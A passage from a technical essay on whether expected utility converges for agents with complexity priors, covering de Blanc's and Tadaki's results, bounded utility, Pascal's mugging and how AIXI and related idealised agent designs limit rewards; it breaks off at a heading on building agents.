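His theorem doesn't apply to this function, because the theorem requires a program that can certify arbitrarily large utilities. The argument that no program can compute K also rules out such certificates, because a short program could search for a certificate and print the sequence it certified as complex. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) attributes to Kolmogorov the general theorem that no unbounded computable function stays below K, even if it is defined on only some inputs.

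Whether the remark is true depends on the prior. De Blanc's example prior gives program number i a weight of 2^(−i), then rescales the weights. Program number i has about log i bits. A program that runs environment i against a computable policy prints the resulting perceptions, so their complexity is at most about 2 log i + c for some constant c. The expected utility before rescaling is therefore at most the sum of (2 log i + c)/2^i, which is finite because the sum of (log i)/2^i is about 0.73 (derived here). The policy must be computable. If an uncomputable policy runs in an environment that copies the agent's actions into its perceptions, no program prints the resulting sequence, so the sequence has infinite complexity.

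This prior falls off much faster with program length than the Solomonoff prior. A ten-bit program has a number of around 1,000, so its weight is about 10^(−301), compared with about one in a thousand under the Solomonoff prior.

Under the Solomonoff prior the remark fails. The Shannon entropy of a distribution is the average of log(1/p), roughly the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome. A string s has a Solomonoff weight of about 2^(−K(s)), so log(1/p) is K(s) up to a constant, and the expected complexity is the entropy. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that this entropy is infinite. His proof is by contradiction:

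1. Suppose that the sum of K(s)·2^(−K(s)) over all strings is at most some number d.
2. Then the weights r(s) = K(s)·2^(−K(s))/d add up to at most 1. A computer can approximate them from below, because its estimates of K only fall, and x/2^x rises as x falls (apart from the very smallest values).
3. The Solomonoff weights match any such weights up to a constant factor, so r(s) ≤ c·2^(−K(s)) for some c.
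4. Cancelling 2^(−K(s)) leaves K(s) ≤ c·d for every string, but K has no upper limit.

Tadaki's theorem also covers slower functions of K, such as log log K, so softening the utility doesn't help.

A more direct argument shows where the utility comes from. Consider all strings of 2^k bits. A program can contain such a string literally, with a short code for k in front, so the string has a weight of at least 2^(−2^k)/(C·k²). There are 2^(2^k) of these strings, and at least half have a complexity of 2^k − 1 or more, because there are too few shorter programs. Together they contribute at least

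(2^k − 1)/(2C·k²)

which grows without limit, as in the short proof for computable utilities (derived here). The agent can't search for a complex string, but it can consider a world that tosses 2^k coins, and most results will do.

The growth premise in de Blanc's theorem is sufficient for divergence but not necessary. Complexity does not satisfy the premise, yet its expectation diverges under the best-known complexity prior.

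### The fastest growth that converges

Complexity is high for nearly all large numbers. A function that ignores those and responds only to the simplest numbers grows much more slowly. Let outcomes be numbers, such as numbers of lives saved, and define

f(n) = the least K(m) over all m ≥ n

A random number with 80 digits has a complexity of more than 260 bits, but its value under f is lower, because 10^100 is larger and has a shorter program. The function never decreases. It is also unbounded, because for any k only finitely many numbers have a complexity below k, and f is at least k after the last of them.

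The expected value of f is the sum, over k = 1, 2, 3, …, of the probability that f is at least k. This probability is the prior's weight on all numbers beyond the last one with complexity below k. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) compares several versions of the busy beaver function, and its method bounds this weight.

Fix a number j, and let a computer run all programs in parallel, recording the weight it has found for each number. It also keeps a list. Whenever the weight beyond the last listed number exceeds 2^(−j), it lists a new number, larger than any it has found. Each new entry leaves more than 2^(−j) of weight behind it, and the total is at most 1, so there are fewer than 2^j of these steps. At most 2^(−j) of weight lies beyond the final entry. But j and a position in the list are enough to identify that entry, which takes about j + 2 log j bits plus a constant.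 So at most 2^(−j) of the weight lies beyond the last number of that complexity. Writing k for j + 2 log j plus the constant, the weight beyond the last number of complexity k is at most

C·k²/2^k

for some constant C. The sum of k²/2^k is 6, so the expected value of f is finite. Andreev's other theorem implies that some power of k has to stay in the bound, since for infinitely many k the weight is at least k/2^k, but this doesn't affect convergence.

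A short calculation locates the limit for every utility function that is never negative and never decreases as n grows (derived here). Suppose such a function U has a finite expected utility M. For any n, some number m ≥ n has complexity f(n), so its weight is at least 2^(−f(n)). Its utility is at least U(n), and its term in the sum can't exceed M. Therefore

U(n) ≤ M·2^(f(n))

The expectation of 2^(s·f(n)) is finite for every s below 1, because the sum of 2^(s·k)·k²/2^k converges. It diverges at s = 1, because for every k, the number right after the last one of complexity below k has complexity at most k plus a constant, and so contributes at least a fixed positive amount to the expectation.

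Every unbounded computable function that never decreases eventually exceeds this limit. Let g be such a function, and let n_k be the first number at which g reaches 2^k. The search program from the short proof finds n_k from k alone, so for large k the number n_(k+1) has complexity below k. Between n_k and n_(k+1), f is therefore below k, so 2^f is below 2^k, while g is at least 2^k. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes f as tending to infinity "incredibly slowly".

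Such a utility function would be of little use to an agent. If some 300-bit program prints 3↑↑↑3, then f is at most 300 for every number up to 3↑↑↑3, so saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth less than 300 units more than saving one. Since f takes only whole-number values, it is constant over enormous stretches, and the agent would be indifferent between most pairs of outcomes that people care about.

The agent also couldn't find out where the steps are. According to *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011), the last number with complexity at most m is, up to a constant added to m, the longest running time of any halting program of at most m bits. A program that could find where f passes each m would therefore solve the halting problem, since every halting program slightly shorter than m bits finishes within that number of steps. The agent could only approximate its utilities from above, lowering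 the estimate whenever it found a shorter program. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) proves that such approximations come with no guarantee. They eventually converge to the right value, but after any amount of computing time the estimate is still too high for many strings.

### What a bound guarantees

If utility is bounded, expected utility always converges, and improbable hypotheses have a limited effect. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and R, and the agent ignores a set of hypotheses with total probability e. In each ignored hypothesis, the utilities of two actions differ by at most R, so ignoring the set changes the difference in their expected utilities by at most e·R. If R is 1 and e is one in a million, an action that leads by 0.01 still leads when the agent includes the ignored hypotheses.

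In the earlier table, hypothesis k has probability 2^(−k) and pays 4^k on action a or b alternately, and the preferred action changed each time another hypothesis was included. If no payoff can exceed 64, the terms of a's expected utility minus b's are 2, −4, 8, −4, 2, −1, …, and their running sum is 2, −2, 6, 2, 4, 3, 3.5, …. The sum settles at about 3.33, so a is better, and no hypothesis after the third changes the ranking.

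A bound gives each comparison a definite answer, but a different bound may give the opposite one. With a cap of 256, the difference settles at about −4.67 and b is better. With a cap of 1,024, it settles at about 11.33 and a is better again (derived here).

A machine that approximates a Solomonoff prior also can't tell how much probability it is ignoring. It can add up the weight of the programs that have halted, but it can't compute how much of the rest belongs to programs that will halt later. Chaitin showed that the total weight of the Solomonoff prior is a random number, in the sense that its first n binary digits can't be described in much fewer than n bits. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* proves that the time a computable sum of this kind takes to converge grows about as fast as the busy beaver function, so getting within 2^(−m) of the total takes about as long as running the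 slowest m-bit program that halts.

Still, a program of ℓ bits that halts late can shift the comparison by at most R/2^ℓ before rescaling, however large a number it prints. If one action is better, the machine eventually ranks it higher and never switches back. The payoff-penalising prior achieved this too, but by tying the agent's beliefs to its values. An agent with bounded utility can believe in a universe of 3↑↑↑3 people on ordinary evidence.

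### How large the bound is

Suppose that saving N lives has utility

U(N) = N/(N + s)

where s is a constant. Utility is 0 for no lives, 1/2 for s lives, and always below 1. For N much smaller than s, it is close to N/s, so saving twice as many lives is almost exactly twice as good. Far above s, additional lives make almost no difference.

Suppose the agent must choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble that saves N lives with probability p. Saving one life for certain has an expected utility of 1/(1 + s). The gamble has an expected utility of p·N/(N + s), which is less than p, so the agent takes it only if p is greater than 1/(1 + s). The table gives the lowest probability at which the agent accepts the gamble (derived here).

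| Lives promised | s = 10^10 | s = 10^50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10^10 | 2 × 10^(−10) | 10^(−10) |
| 10^20 | 10^(−10) | 10^(−20) |
| 10^50 | 10^(−10) | 2 × 10^(−50) |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 10^(−10) | 10^(−50) |

Both agents treat ordinary rescues alike, but they differ about the mugger. If the five dollars he demands could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the agent with s = 10^10 pays only if the probability that he is telling the truth is above about 10^(−13). With s = 10^50, the threshold is 10^(−53). At the probability of 10^(−20) used earlier for his honesty and his powers, the first agent refuses and the second pays.

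A participant in *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected to a proposal to design agents with bounded utility, arguing that the bounds are arbitrary and that Pascal's mugging still works if they are wide enough. The calculation supports the objection. A bound makes an infinite problem finite, but a wide bound can leave the agent's behaviour almost unchanged.

The threshold also applies to the combined effect of all improbable outcomes, including those nobody mentions. If the total probability that some trivial act saves an enormous population exceeds the total probability that it destroys such a population by 10^(−40), the agent with s = 10^50 should perform the act even if one person dies as a result.

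Larger questions also depend on s. Strong longtermism, for example, holds that safeguarding the distant future should come before nearly everything else. According to *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, the case for this view relies on a slight chance that the distant future will hold an enormous amount of value. Suppose a project has one chance in 10^12 of saving a future of 10^50 lives. With s = 10^10, the project is worth 10^(−12), a hundredth of the value of saving one life for certain. With s = 10^50, it is worth about 5 × 10^37 times as much as saving that life (derived here).

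### Reasons to accept a bound

Mennen argued against both the leverage penalty and the assumption behind it, which he calls the Linear Utility Hypothesis. This is the claim that the value of a person's experiences doesn't depend on what else exists, so that n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one. He offers a choice between two futures. In the first, humanity certainly becomes a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. In the second, it has a 10% chance of reaching 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of going extinct now. Under linear utility the second is ten times better, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would choose the first.

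The probabilities here are ordinary, so the lower credibility of large promises can't explain the choice. With U(N) = N/(N + s), the agent chooses the first future if s is below 10^101 and the gamble if s is above it. But the example doesn't show that utility must be bounded, because an agent whose utility is the logarithm of the population, which is unbounded, also prefers the first future, by 100 to about 10 (derived here).

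One reader thought that Mennen had left out how bad an empty universe would be, and that linear utility with a suitable penalty for extinction would match people's choices. Mennen replied that he could make the populations large enough to dwarf any fixed penalty.

In a second example, you can either live n more normal years, or live the next year and then repeat it n times, losing your memory of it each time. If a life's value were the sum of the values of its years, repeating an above-average year would be better than continuing normally. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the normal life. This counts against adding up experiences separately, but again has no bearing on whether utility is bounded.

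Mennen's argument for a bound comes from the mugger. If utility is unbounded, then for any outcome A that is better than B, and any probability p above zero, some outcome C is good enough that the agent would give up A for a gamble that yields C with probability p and B otherwise. So anyone who would refuse at some fixed p, however good C is, has bounded utility. Refusing an actual mugger is weaker evidence of a bound than Mennen suggests, because the argument keeps the probability fixed as the promise grows, while people may think that larger promises are less likely to be true.

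Another reader objected that people should not always trust such reactions. Most people give about the same to save 1,000 lives as to save 10,000, but on reflection they think this is a mistake. Mennen answered that this reaction should be corrected because both numbers are tiny compared with the world's population, so valuing the larger group less than ten times as much would require a sharp bend in the utility function at an arbitrary place. That argument supports linear utility for small changes, and a function such as N/(N + s) is close to linear for them. The argument doesn't extend to changes as large as everything that exists.

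The economist Robert Aumann argued for a bound on utility, in an argument that Lehmann summarises in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there would be some prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for a gamble that gives the prize with that probability and death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable. Lehmann notes that the argument rules out unbounded utility but not infinite utility. A long and happy life might itself have infinite utility and be the best possible outcome, in which case no prize would justify the gamble.

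Lehmann's exception would not suit an agent with a complexity prior. If some outcome is infinitely better than ordinary ones, any difference in its probability outweighs every finite consideration, so absurd hypotheses about how to reach it would determine every choice (derived here).

A commenter on Mennen's post gave a more formal reason. The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Leonard Savage's version also covers infinite gambles, but its utility functions are always bounded. So neither theorem justifies applying an unbounded utility function to a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

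Mennen had heard a reply to this. If an agent's prior gives outcome n a probability proportional to 1/3^n, no evidence can raise the probabilities to 1/2^n for every n, because the evidence would have to favour large n by an unlimited factor. The agent could then never face that gamble, so its utility function need not cover it. The reply is reasonable for a thin-tailed prior, but under a complexity prior the agent faces a divergent gamble from the beginning.

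### Where to put the bound

These arguments support having a bound but do little to determine its size. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* observes that people have debated at length how to respond to such wagers, but have given much less attention to principled thresholds of value or probability at which a wager becomes suspect.

People's choices give some guidance on the value of s. Anyone who prefers the safe option in the choice between 10^100 and 10^102 people must have s below 10^101. Refusing the mugger at a probability of 10^(−20) requires s below about 10^17. Someone who would give up a life for one chance in 10^18 of saving the whole future can't accept the second limit, so there may be no value of s that fits all of a person's reactions (derived here).

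Soares suggested that utility may have a maximum, equal to the value of the best possible arrangement of everything that exists, in the broadest mathematical sense. This limit would be less arbitrary because it would depend on what is possible rather than on anyone's taste. But nobody knows how large it is, and if it is anywhere near 3↑↑↑3 times the value of a life, it gives no practical protection. Soares distinguished numbers like 10^100, which are large on the scale of the cosmos, from numbers like 3↑↑↑3, which are large only in mathematics. A limit at the cosmic scale would exclude the second kind, but probabilities of about 10^(−100) could still determine the agent's choices.

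### What the agent loses

Beckstead and Thomas would call an agent with U(N) = N/(N + s) timid. Let s be 10^10, and suppose the agent can either save 10^20 lives for certain or try to save 10^30 with a small risk of saving nobody. Saving 10^20 lives has a utility of about 1 − 10^(−10), and saving 10^30 has a utility of about 1 − 10^(−20). The agent therefore refuses the gamble if the risk is above about one in ten billion, although success would save ten billion times as many people.

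A bound has more disturbing effects on losses. Suppose that N deaths have utility −N/(N + s), again with s = 10^10. The agent must choose between 10^20 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing every death, which otherwise kills 10^30 people. The utility of the first option is about −(1 − 10^(−10)) and that of the second is about −(1 − 10^(−9)), so the agent gambles. Once a catastrophe is large enough, the agent hardly cares how much worse it gets and will take reckless gambles to avoid it (derived here).

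In both examples, the agent is nearly indifferent between very large stakes. Raising s moves this near-indifference to larger stakes, but it also makes the agent prefer long shots at lower probabilities. No choice of s removes both problems.

It also matters whose lives count towards N. If each agent counts only the lives it saves itself, many agents can do badly together. Suppose 10^12 agents can each save one life for certain or take an independent one in 10^11 chance of saving 10^100 lives. With s = 10^10, every agent takes the certain life, since 10^(−11) is below the threshold, and together they save 10^12 people. If they had all gambled, ten would have succeeded on average, and the probability of at least one success would have been above 99.99%.

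If the agent instead counts all the lives that exist, its threshold depends on how many there already are. With B lives in existence, one more life adds about s/(B + s)² to its utility, and no promise can add more than s/(B + s). The agent will therefore give up one life for an enormous promise once the promise's probability exceeds about 1/(B + s). If s = 10^10 and the agent is sure that 10^100 people already exist, it will give up a life for a 10^(−100) chance that the promise is kept (derived here). The bound gives such an agent little protection, because the large existing population shrinks the value of one more life along with the value of the promise.

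Unbounded utility has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles and leads to an obsession with infinite outcomes, whether or not one accepts expected utility theory. The case against unbounded utility is stronger for an agent with a complexity prior and a computable unbounded utility function, because its expected utilities cannot guide its choices at all.

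### A fixed total weight for all observers

Some people accept a bound but want to keep utility linear in lives. In his second post, Mennen describes a way to do both. Each experience in the universe gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the utility of a universe is the weighted sum of the values of its experiences. If the value of a single experience is bounded, so is the sum, and every expected utility converges.

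The weights could be a physical fact, as in Yudkowsky's idea of a limited amount of "reality fluid" that makes experiences real, or they could describe only what the agent cares about. In a finite universe with n equally weighted people, each person has a weight of 1/n, and utility is the average value of a life.

Suppose the agent thinks its own weight is 10^(−100). The mugger is then claiming to control minds with a combined weight 3↑↑↑3 times the agent's own. Since the total weight is 1, this can be true only if the agent's weight is at most 1/3↑↑↑3, far smaller than it believed. Mennen says the agent will refuse if it gives the mugger's claim a probability below 10^(−100).

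A mugger would be more persuasive if he claimed only to control everyone else, without disputing the agent's weight. If the agent gives this claim a probability of 10^(−20), the expected benefit of paying is about 10^(−20), while the agent's entire life has a weight of 10^(−100). The agent therefore pays, unless the weights also serve as its probabilities of being each person, as in the leverage argument. The agent's own weight has the same role as 1/s in the earlier formula, so a fixed total weight guarantees convergence but still lets very unlikely outcomes determine the agent's choices (derived here).

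Mennen worries instead that there may be no such physical weighting. Nobody has strong reasons to believe in one, let alone with probability 1, so an agent would still need preferences about universes without it. If the weights are only a matter of preference, he sees no reason to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience elsewhere. A reader added that an infinite universe might look the same everywhere, in which case no location would be easier to specify than any other and there would be no natural way to assign finite weights. Another reader thought some weighting was unavoidable, because if everything has infinitely many copies, nobody can care about all of them equally and still have preferences.

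Mennen also questions the intuition that makes linear utility attractive, which is that distant events don't affect the value of what happens here. Suppose you can save only one of Alice and Bob, and you then learn that someone has just made a copy of Alice, who is on her way to live on a distant planet. Mennen would count this in favour of saving Bob, because he has no copy that would survive him.

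Christiano reaches a similar view from his intuitions about whole universes. Within one universe, he thinks twice as much flourishing is close to twice as good. But if two equally simple universes contain 10^20 and 10^30 people, he thinks the larger might matter twice as much, 1.000001 times as much, or the same, but not 10^10 times as much. He points out that a program that copies the smaller universe 10^10 times is only slightly longer, and that the expected number of observers already comes mainly from universes copied 3↑↑↑3 times. The comparison between 10^20 and 10^30 therefore doesn't guide an agent that values universes by their size.

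Soares wondered whether this meant that flourishing has a maximum, which a universe reaches once it is large enough to contain every distinct kind of flourishing civilisation. He had conflicting intuitions about whether a second, identical copy of some happy people is worthless or as good as the first. Christiano was not drawn to counting only distinct experiences, and thought every concrete version of that view also had crazy consequences.

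If a universe's value doesn't depend on its size, small universes gain influence at the expense of large ones. Suppose each life in a universe of n people is worth 1/n. In a world of 10^10 people, saving 1,000 of them is worth 10^(−7). If you also assign a one-in-a-million probability to being the only person who exists, your own life is worth at least 10^(−6) in expectation. This valuation then implies that you should save yourself and let the thousand others die, because of a hypothesis you think is almost certainly false (derived here). Christiano's view avoids this by applying only to reasonably large universes, which requires deciding how large is large enough.

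## What does the result mean for AIXI and other idealised AI designs?

AIXI, the best-known agent with a complexity prior, has a bounded utility function, so de Blanc's theorems do not apply to it. Its utility is bounded because rewards come from a finite list and the weights that discount later rewards have a finite sum. Hutter adopted limits of this kind by 2003, four years before de Blanc's first proof. Agents that pursue something other than reward need a bound from another source, and some don't have one.

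### How AIXI values a policy

AIXI acts and perceives in turns, as in the 2009 theorem. Each percept contains an observation and a numerical reward, and AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that he includes the reward because people will eventually be the agent's environment and will want to tell it what is good and what is wrong.

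AIXI's beliefs are a weighted average of all the environments in its prior. An environment ν gives a probability to each sequence of percepts that might follow the agent's actions, and its weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) writes the average, called ξ, as

ξ(percepts | actions) = sum over all ν of w(ν)·ν(percepts | actions)

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. A policy's value is

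V = sum over all steps t of γ_t · (expected reward at step t)

where γ_t is the discount weight of step t. The expected reward at step t is an average over every history of t steps that the policy could lead to, with each history weighted by its probability under ξ.

For example, suppose γ_t = 1/2^t and only two environments are possible. One has a weight of 0.6 and gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The other has a weight of 0.4 and gives a reward of 1 at every step from step 3 onwards, so its discounted total is 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. The policy's value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.7.

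If no reward exceeds r_max and the discount weights add up to G, no history or policy can be worth more than r_max·G, however many environments the prior contains. This generalises the earlier bound on discounted rewards.

Hutter's 2003 presentation uses a finite lifetime of m steps instead of a discount. It assumes finitely many percepts and actions, and rewards between 0 and r_max. Either finitely many percepts or bounded rewards would be enough to make the expectations exist, and finitely many actions ensure that some action is best. Hutter keeps m finite because the total reward might grow without bound as m increases. He has in mind rewards of 0 or 1 and a lifetime of around 2^32 steps, so the agent's total reward can't exceed about 4.3 billion.

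### Dropping a condition

If the reward at a single step has no limit, every policy's expected utility diverges, whatever the discount. An earlier example showed this with a reward of 2^k at step 1,000.

Finite values also require the discount weights to have a finite sum. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let w be the weight of the environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward at each step is at least w, so the value of every policy is at least w times the sum of the discount weights. If that sum is infinite, every policy has infinite value, even if w is 10^(−30). With rewards in this range, values are therefore finite exactly when the discount weights have a finite sum (derived here).

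Without a discount, comparing policies by the difference in their values doesn't help, because that difference can be undefined. One environment gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent's first action is *a* and no reward otherwise, and another does the same for *b*. In the difference between a policy that starts with *a* and one that starts with *b*, the first environment contributes +∞ and the second contributes −∞ (derived here).

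### Environments that stop responding

De Blanc required positive probability only for environments that always return a percept. AIXI's prior also includes programs that may stop producing percepts partway through, because no algorithm can filter them out. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1, and AIXI's designers have to decide how to interpret the missing probability.

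The usual value function assigns no further reward once an environment stops, as if the agent had died. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, gives an example with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. With γ_t = 1/2^t, always choosing action 1 has value 1, and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3.

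The paper's alternative is to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance and assume the worst history that is still possible. Since the worst reward in the example is 1, silence counts as a reward of 1 at every later step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers the action it avoided under the death interpretation (derived here).

If all utilities lie between 0 and R and the total missing probability is L, this choice of interpretation changes a policy's value by at most L·R (derived here). Without a bound on utility, it could change the value by any amount.

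### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same prior to define a score for intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ))·V(μ, π)

where V(μ, π) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ. There is no separate discount, so the score needs another limit on rewards.

Papers describe this limit on rewards differently. *Universal Intelligence* requires environments to be "reward summable", and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) requires the sum of rewards to be finitely bounded. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) assumes "for technical reasons" that all values are below some constant c. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) limits total reward to less than 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) instead adds a discount and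 keeps each reward between 0 and 1, to make clear that the sum converges.

The same limit on total reward has to apply to all environments, as it does with c or 1. A finite total in each environment would not be enough, because the earlier environments that give a reward of 2^k once and nothing afterwards all have finite totals, but together they would give every agent an infinite score, even one that acts at random (derived here).

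*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) notes that an agent's value in an environment can be undefined, and includes only environments where it is always defined. It also says that Legg and Hutter left any discounting to the environments. An environment may give rewards of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, but it can't give a reward of 1 forever.

Enforcing the limit is easy when rewards are never negative. A routine added to any environment's program can keep a running total of rewards and replace with 0 any reward that would bring the total to 1 or more. This leaves environments that already respect the limit unchanged and adds only a fixed number of bits to the program (derived here).

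With the limit in place, the score is finite but depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that a suitable machine can bring an agent's score as close as we like to its value in any single environment. The machine does this by giving that environment a weight of almost 1, while bounded rewards keep the others from contributing much. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the measure.

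More recent designs also limit rewards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, which predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. AIQI adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and rounds the total down to a multiple of 1/M. This leaves only M possible values, from 0 to (M − 1)/M. With M = 100, a total of 0.4567 becomes 0.45. The expected reward for an action is then a sum of at most 100 terms, so the expectation can't diverge under any prior.

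### Goals other than reward

AIXI is designed only to maximise its reward signal. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong post by Anja, compares the signal to bars on a screen that AIXI tries to push as high as possible by any means. Anja proposed replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to each possible history of actions and percepts.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes this idea rigorous. The utility function u assigns a nonnegative number to every history, including those that end early. A policy's value is the average of u over the histories it could lead to under ξ, and the agent follows the policy with the highest value. The only other requirement is that u be continuous, so that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

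The requirement guarantees that a best policy exists, which may not be the case even when the utility function is bounded. In the paper's version of the earlier waiting example, the agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first chooses action 1 at step t, and nothing if it waits forever. This utility function is not continuous, because a history can match endless waiting for a million steps and still have a utility above 0.999999.

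Discounting restores a best policy. With γ_t = 1/2^t, acting at step 2 is worth 1/8, acting at step 3 is worth 1/12, and acting later is worth still less, so the agent acts at step 2 (derived here).

The paper proves that a best policy exists from continuity and from the compactness of the space of histories, a property it has because there are finitely many actions and percepts. The idea behind such a proof is as follows (the steps are derived here):

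1. Take a list of policies whose values approach the highest value that any policy can approach.
2. There are only finitely many ways to act during the first step, so infinitely many policies on the list agree there. Among those, infinitely many also agree on every possible situation at the second step, and so on.
3. These choices define a limit policy. For every n, it acts as infinitely many policies on the list do for the first n steps.
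4. Two policies that act alike for n steps lead to the same histories, with the same probabilities, up to that point. By continuity, their values differ by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. The limit policy therefore reaches the highest value.

In the waiting example, this method would produce the policy of waiting forever. The method fails at the last step, because waiting forever is worth far less than waiting a very long time.

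### Why continuity implies a bound

The definition in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* requires only that utility be continuous, but continuity implies that utility is bounded if there are finitely many actions and percepts. A finite history is *open-ended* if the utilities of its continuations have no upper limit.

1. Suppose u is unbounded. Then the empty history, which every history continues, is open-ended.
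2. An open-ended history has finitely many one-step extensions. If the utilities that continue each extension had an upper limit, the largest of these limits would apply to all of them. So at least one extension is open-ended.
3. Repeating step 2 produces an infinite history h, and every beginning of h is open-ended.
4. The utility u(h) is some finite number. By continuity, there is an n such that every history that agrees with h for n steps has a utility of at most u(h) + 1. But the first n steps of h are open-ended, which is a contradiction.

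So u is bounded (derived here). Steps 2 and 3 are an instance of Kőnig's lemma, by which an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point contains an infinite path.

An unbounded utility function over histories must therefore be discontinuous, or there must be infinitely many possible actions or percepts. The earlier example, which counts the 1s before the first 0, is discontinuous because an endless run of 1s has utility 0, while histories that match it for a long time can have enormous utilities. If percepts can be any whole number, utility can equal the first percept. This function is continuous because the first step determines its value. De Blanc's theorem applies to both examples, and every policy has infinite expected utility before the agent has seen anything.

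The bound on utility can be enormous even when the set of percepts is finite. Suppose the agent's only percept is a screen that displays twenty characters, and its utility is the number shown there, in ordinary or up-arrow notation. Utility is bounded because the screen has finitely many possible displays. But one of them is "3↑↑↑↑3", and the agent's choices will depend mostly on its tiny chances of seeing that number or a larger one (derived here).

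### Utility that depends on the world

Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (December 2012), mentioned earlier, goes further than Anja's proposal by making utility depend on the program q that runs the world, and not only on what the agent can see. For a finite lifetime, the agent considers every program that reproduces its observations so far and compares policies by the sum of

U(q, actions)·2^(−ℓ(q))

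where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Mennen says that such an agent is in no danger of tampering with its own input, since only what happens in q counts. All U has to do, he writes, is calculate everything that happens and decide how desirable it is. That task hides most of the difficulty, because U would have to recognise people or happiness inside an arbitrary program.

For infinite lifetimes, Mennen also requires utility to be continuous, but only in the actions. For each program, if a list of action sequences approaches some sequence, the utilities of those in the list must approach the utility of that sequence.

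This weaker condition doesn't imply a bound. Suppose U(q, actions) is the number of happy lives in world q, whatever the agent does. U is then constant within each program, and so continuous in the actions. But there are infinitely many programs, and some contain 3↑↑↑3 lives or more. The Kőnig argument bounds U within each program but not across all programs (derived here). Mennen therefore has to assume a bound separately, and his proof that a best policy exists relies on it. He sets aside programs whose total weight is so small that, given the bound, they can't noticeably affect any policy's value.

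If U isn't continuous, Mennen suggests that the agent choose some tiny ε at the first step, pick any policy whose value is within ε of the highest value that policies can approach, and follow it forever. In the waiting example, with ε = 0.01, waiting until step 101 is good enough. The agent must keep to its plan, because if it chose again at every step, it could postpone acting forever. An agent that looks a fixed distance ahead at every step also postpones acting forever, because its best plan is always to act at the end of the period it considers (derived here).

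### Agents that seek knowledge

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have no external reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes them as exploring out of a desire for surprise, and distinguishes a "square" version from a "Shannon" version. They are a useful test of the result because surprise seems to have no natural maximum.

The square rule, a simple scoring rule, gives each history h a utility of −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability that the agent's prior gave to h. This utility always lies between −1 and 0, so it never makes expected utility diverge.

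The Shannon rule gives a history h a utility of −log ρ(h), with logarithms to base 2. A history with a prior probability of 1/1,024 has a utility of 10 bits, and utility is unbounded because long histories can be arbitrarily improbable. But the expected utility over a fixed lifetime is the entropy of the possible histories, which can't exceed the logarithm of their number. With 256 possible percepts per step and 1,000 steps, it is at most 8,000 bits. This bound and the other results about these agents are derived here.

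Over an infinite lifetime with no discount, the total expected surprise is infinite under every policy, because the prior includes an environment that produces random percepts forever. A suitable discount makes the total finite. A program can store any t percepts in about 8t bits, plus the bits needed to specify t, so the total surprise in a history of t steps is at most 8t + 2 log t + c bits, where c is a constant. If the agent weights the surprise at step t by 1/2^t, the total is at most about 17.5 + c bits in every history.

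*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* claims to cover Orseau's agents as special cases. This can be true for the Shannon rule only with a limited lifetime or a discount, since an endless random history would otherwise have infinite utility.

If there are infinitely many possible percepts, such as all the whole numbers, the Shannon agent fails at the first step. Tadaki proved that the probabilities a Solomonoff prior gives to these numbers have infinite entropy, so the next percept has infinite expected surprise whatever the agent does. De Blanc's theorem doesn't establish this, because no program can certify that a percept is very surprising, just as none can certify that a string is complex.

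An agent might instead value information about which environment it is in, so that random noise has no value once the agent recognises it. The total information it can expect to gain over its life is at most the entropy of its prior over environments. If environment number i has weight 2^(−i), the entropy is 2 bits. Under the Solomonoff weights the entropy is infinite, and so is the total expected information, at least if every hypothesis is deterministic. The environments that show a 1 for n steps and a 0 afterwards are enough to make it infinite, because learning n gives about K(n) bits. A curious agent with no discount therefore needs a prior that falls off faster than Solomonoff's to keep its expected utility finite, even if each observation is only a 0 or a 1.

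### Building agents

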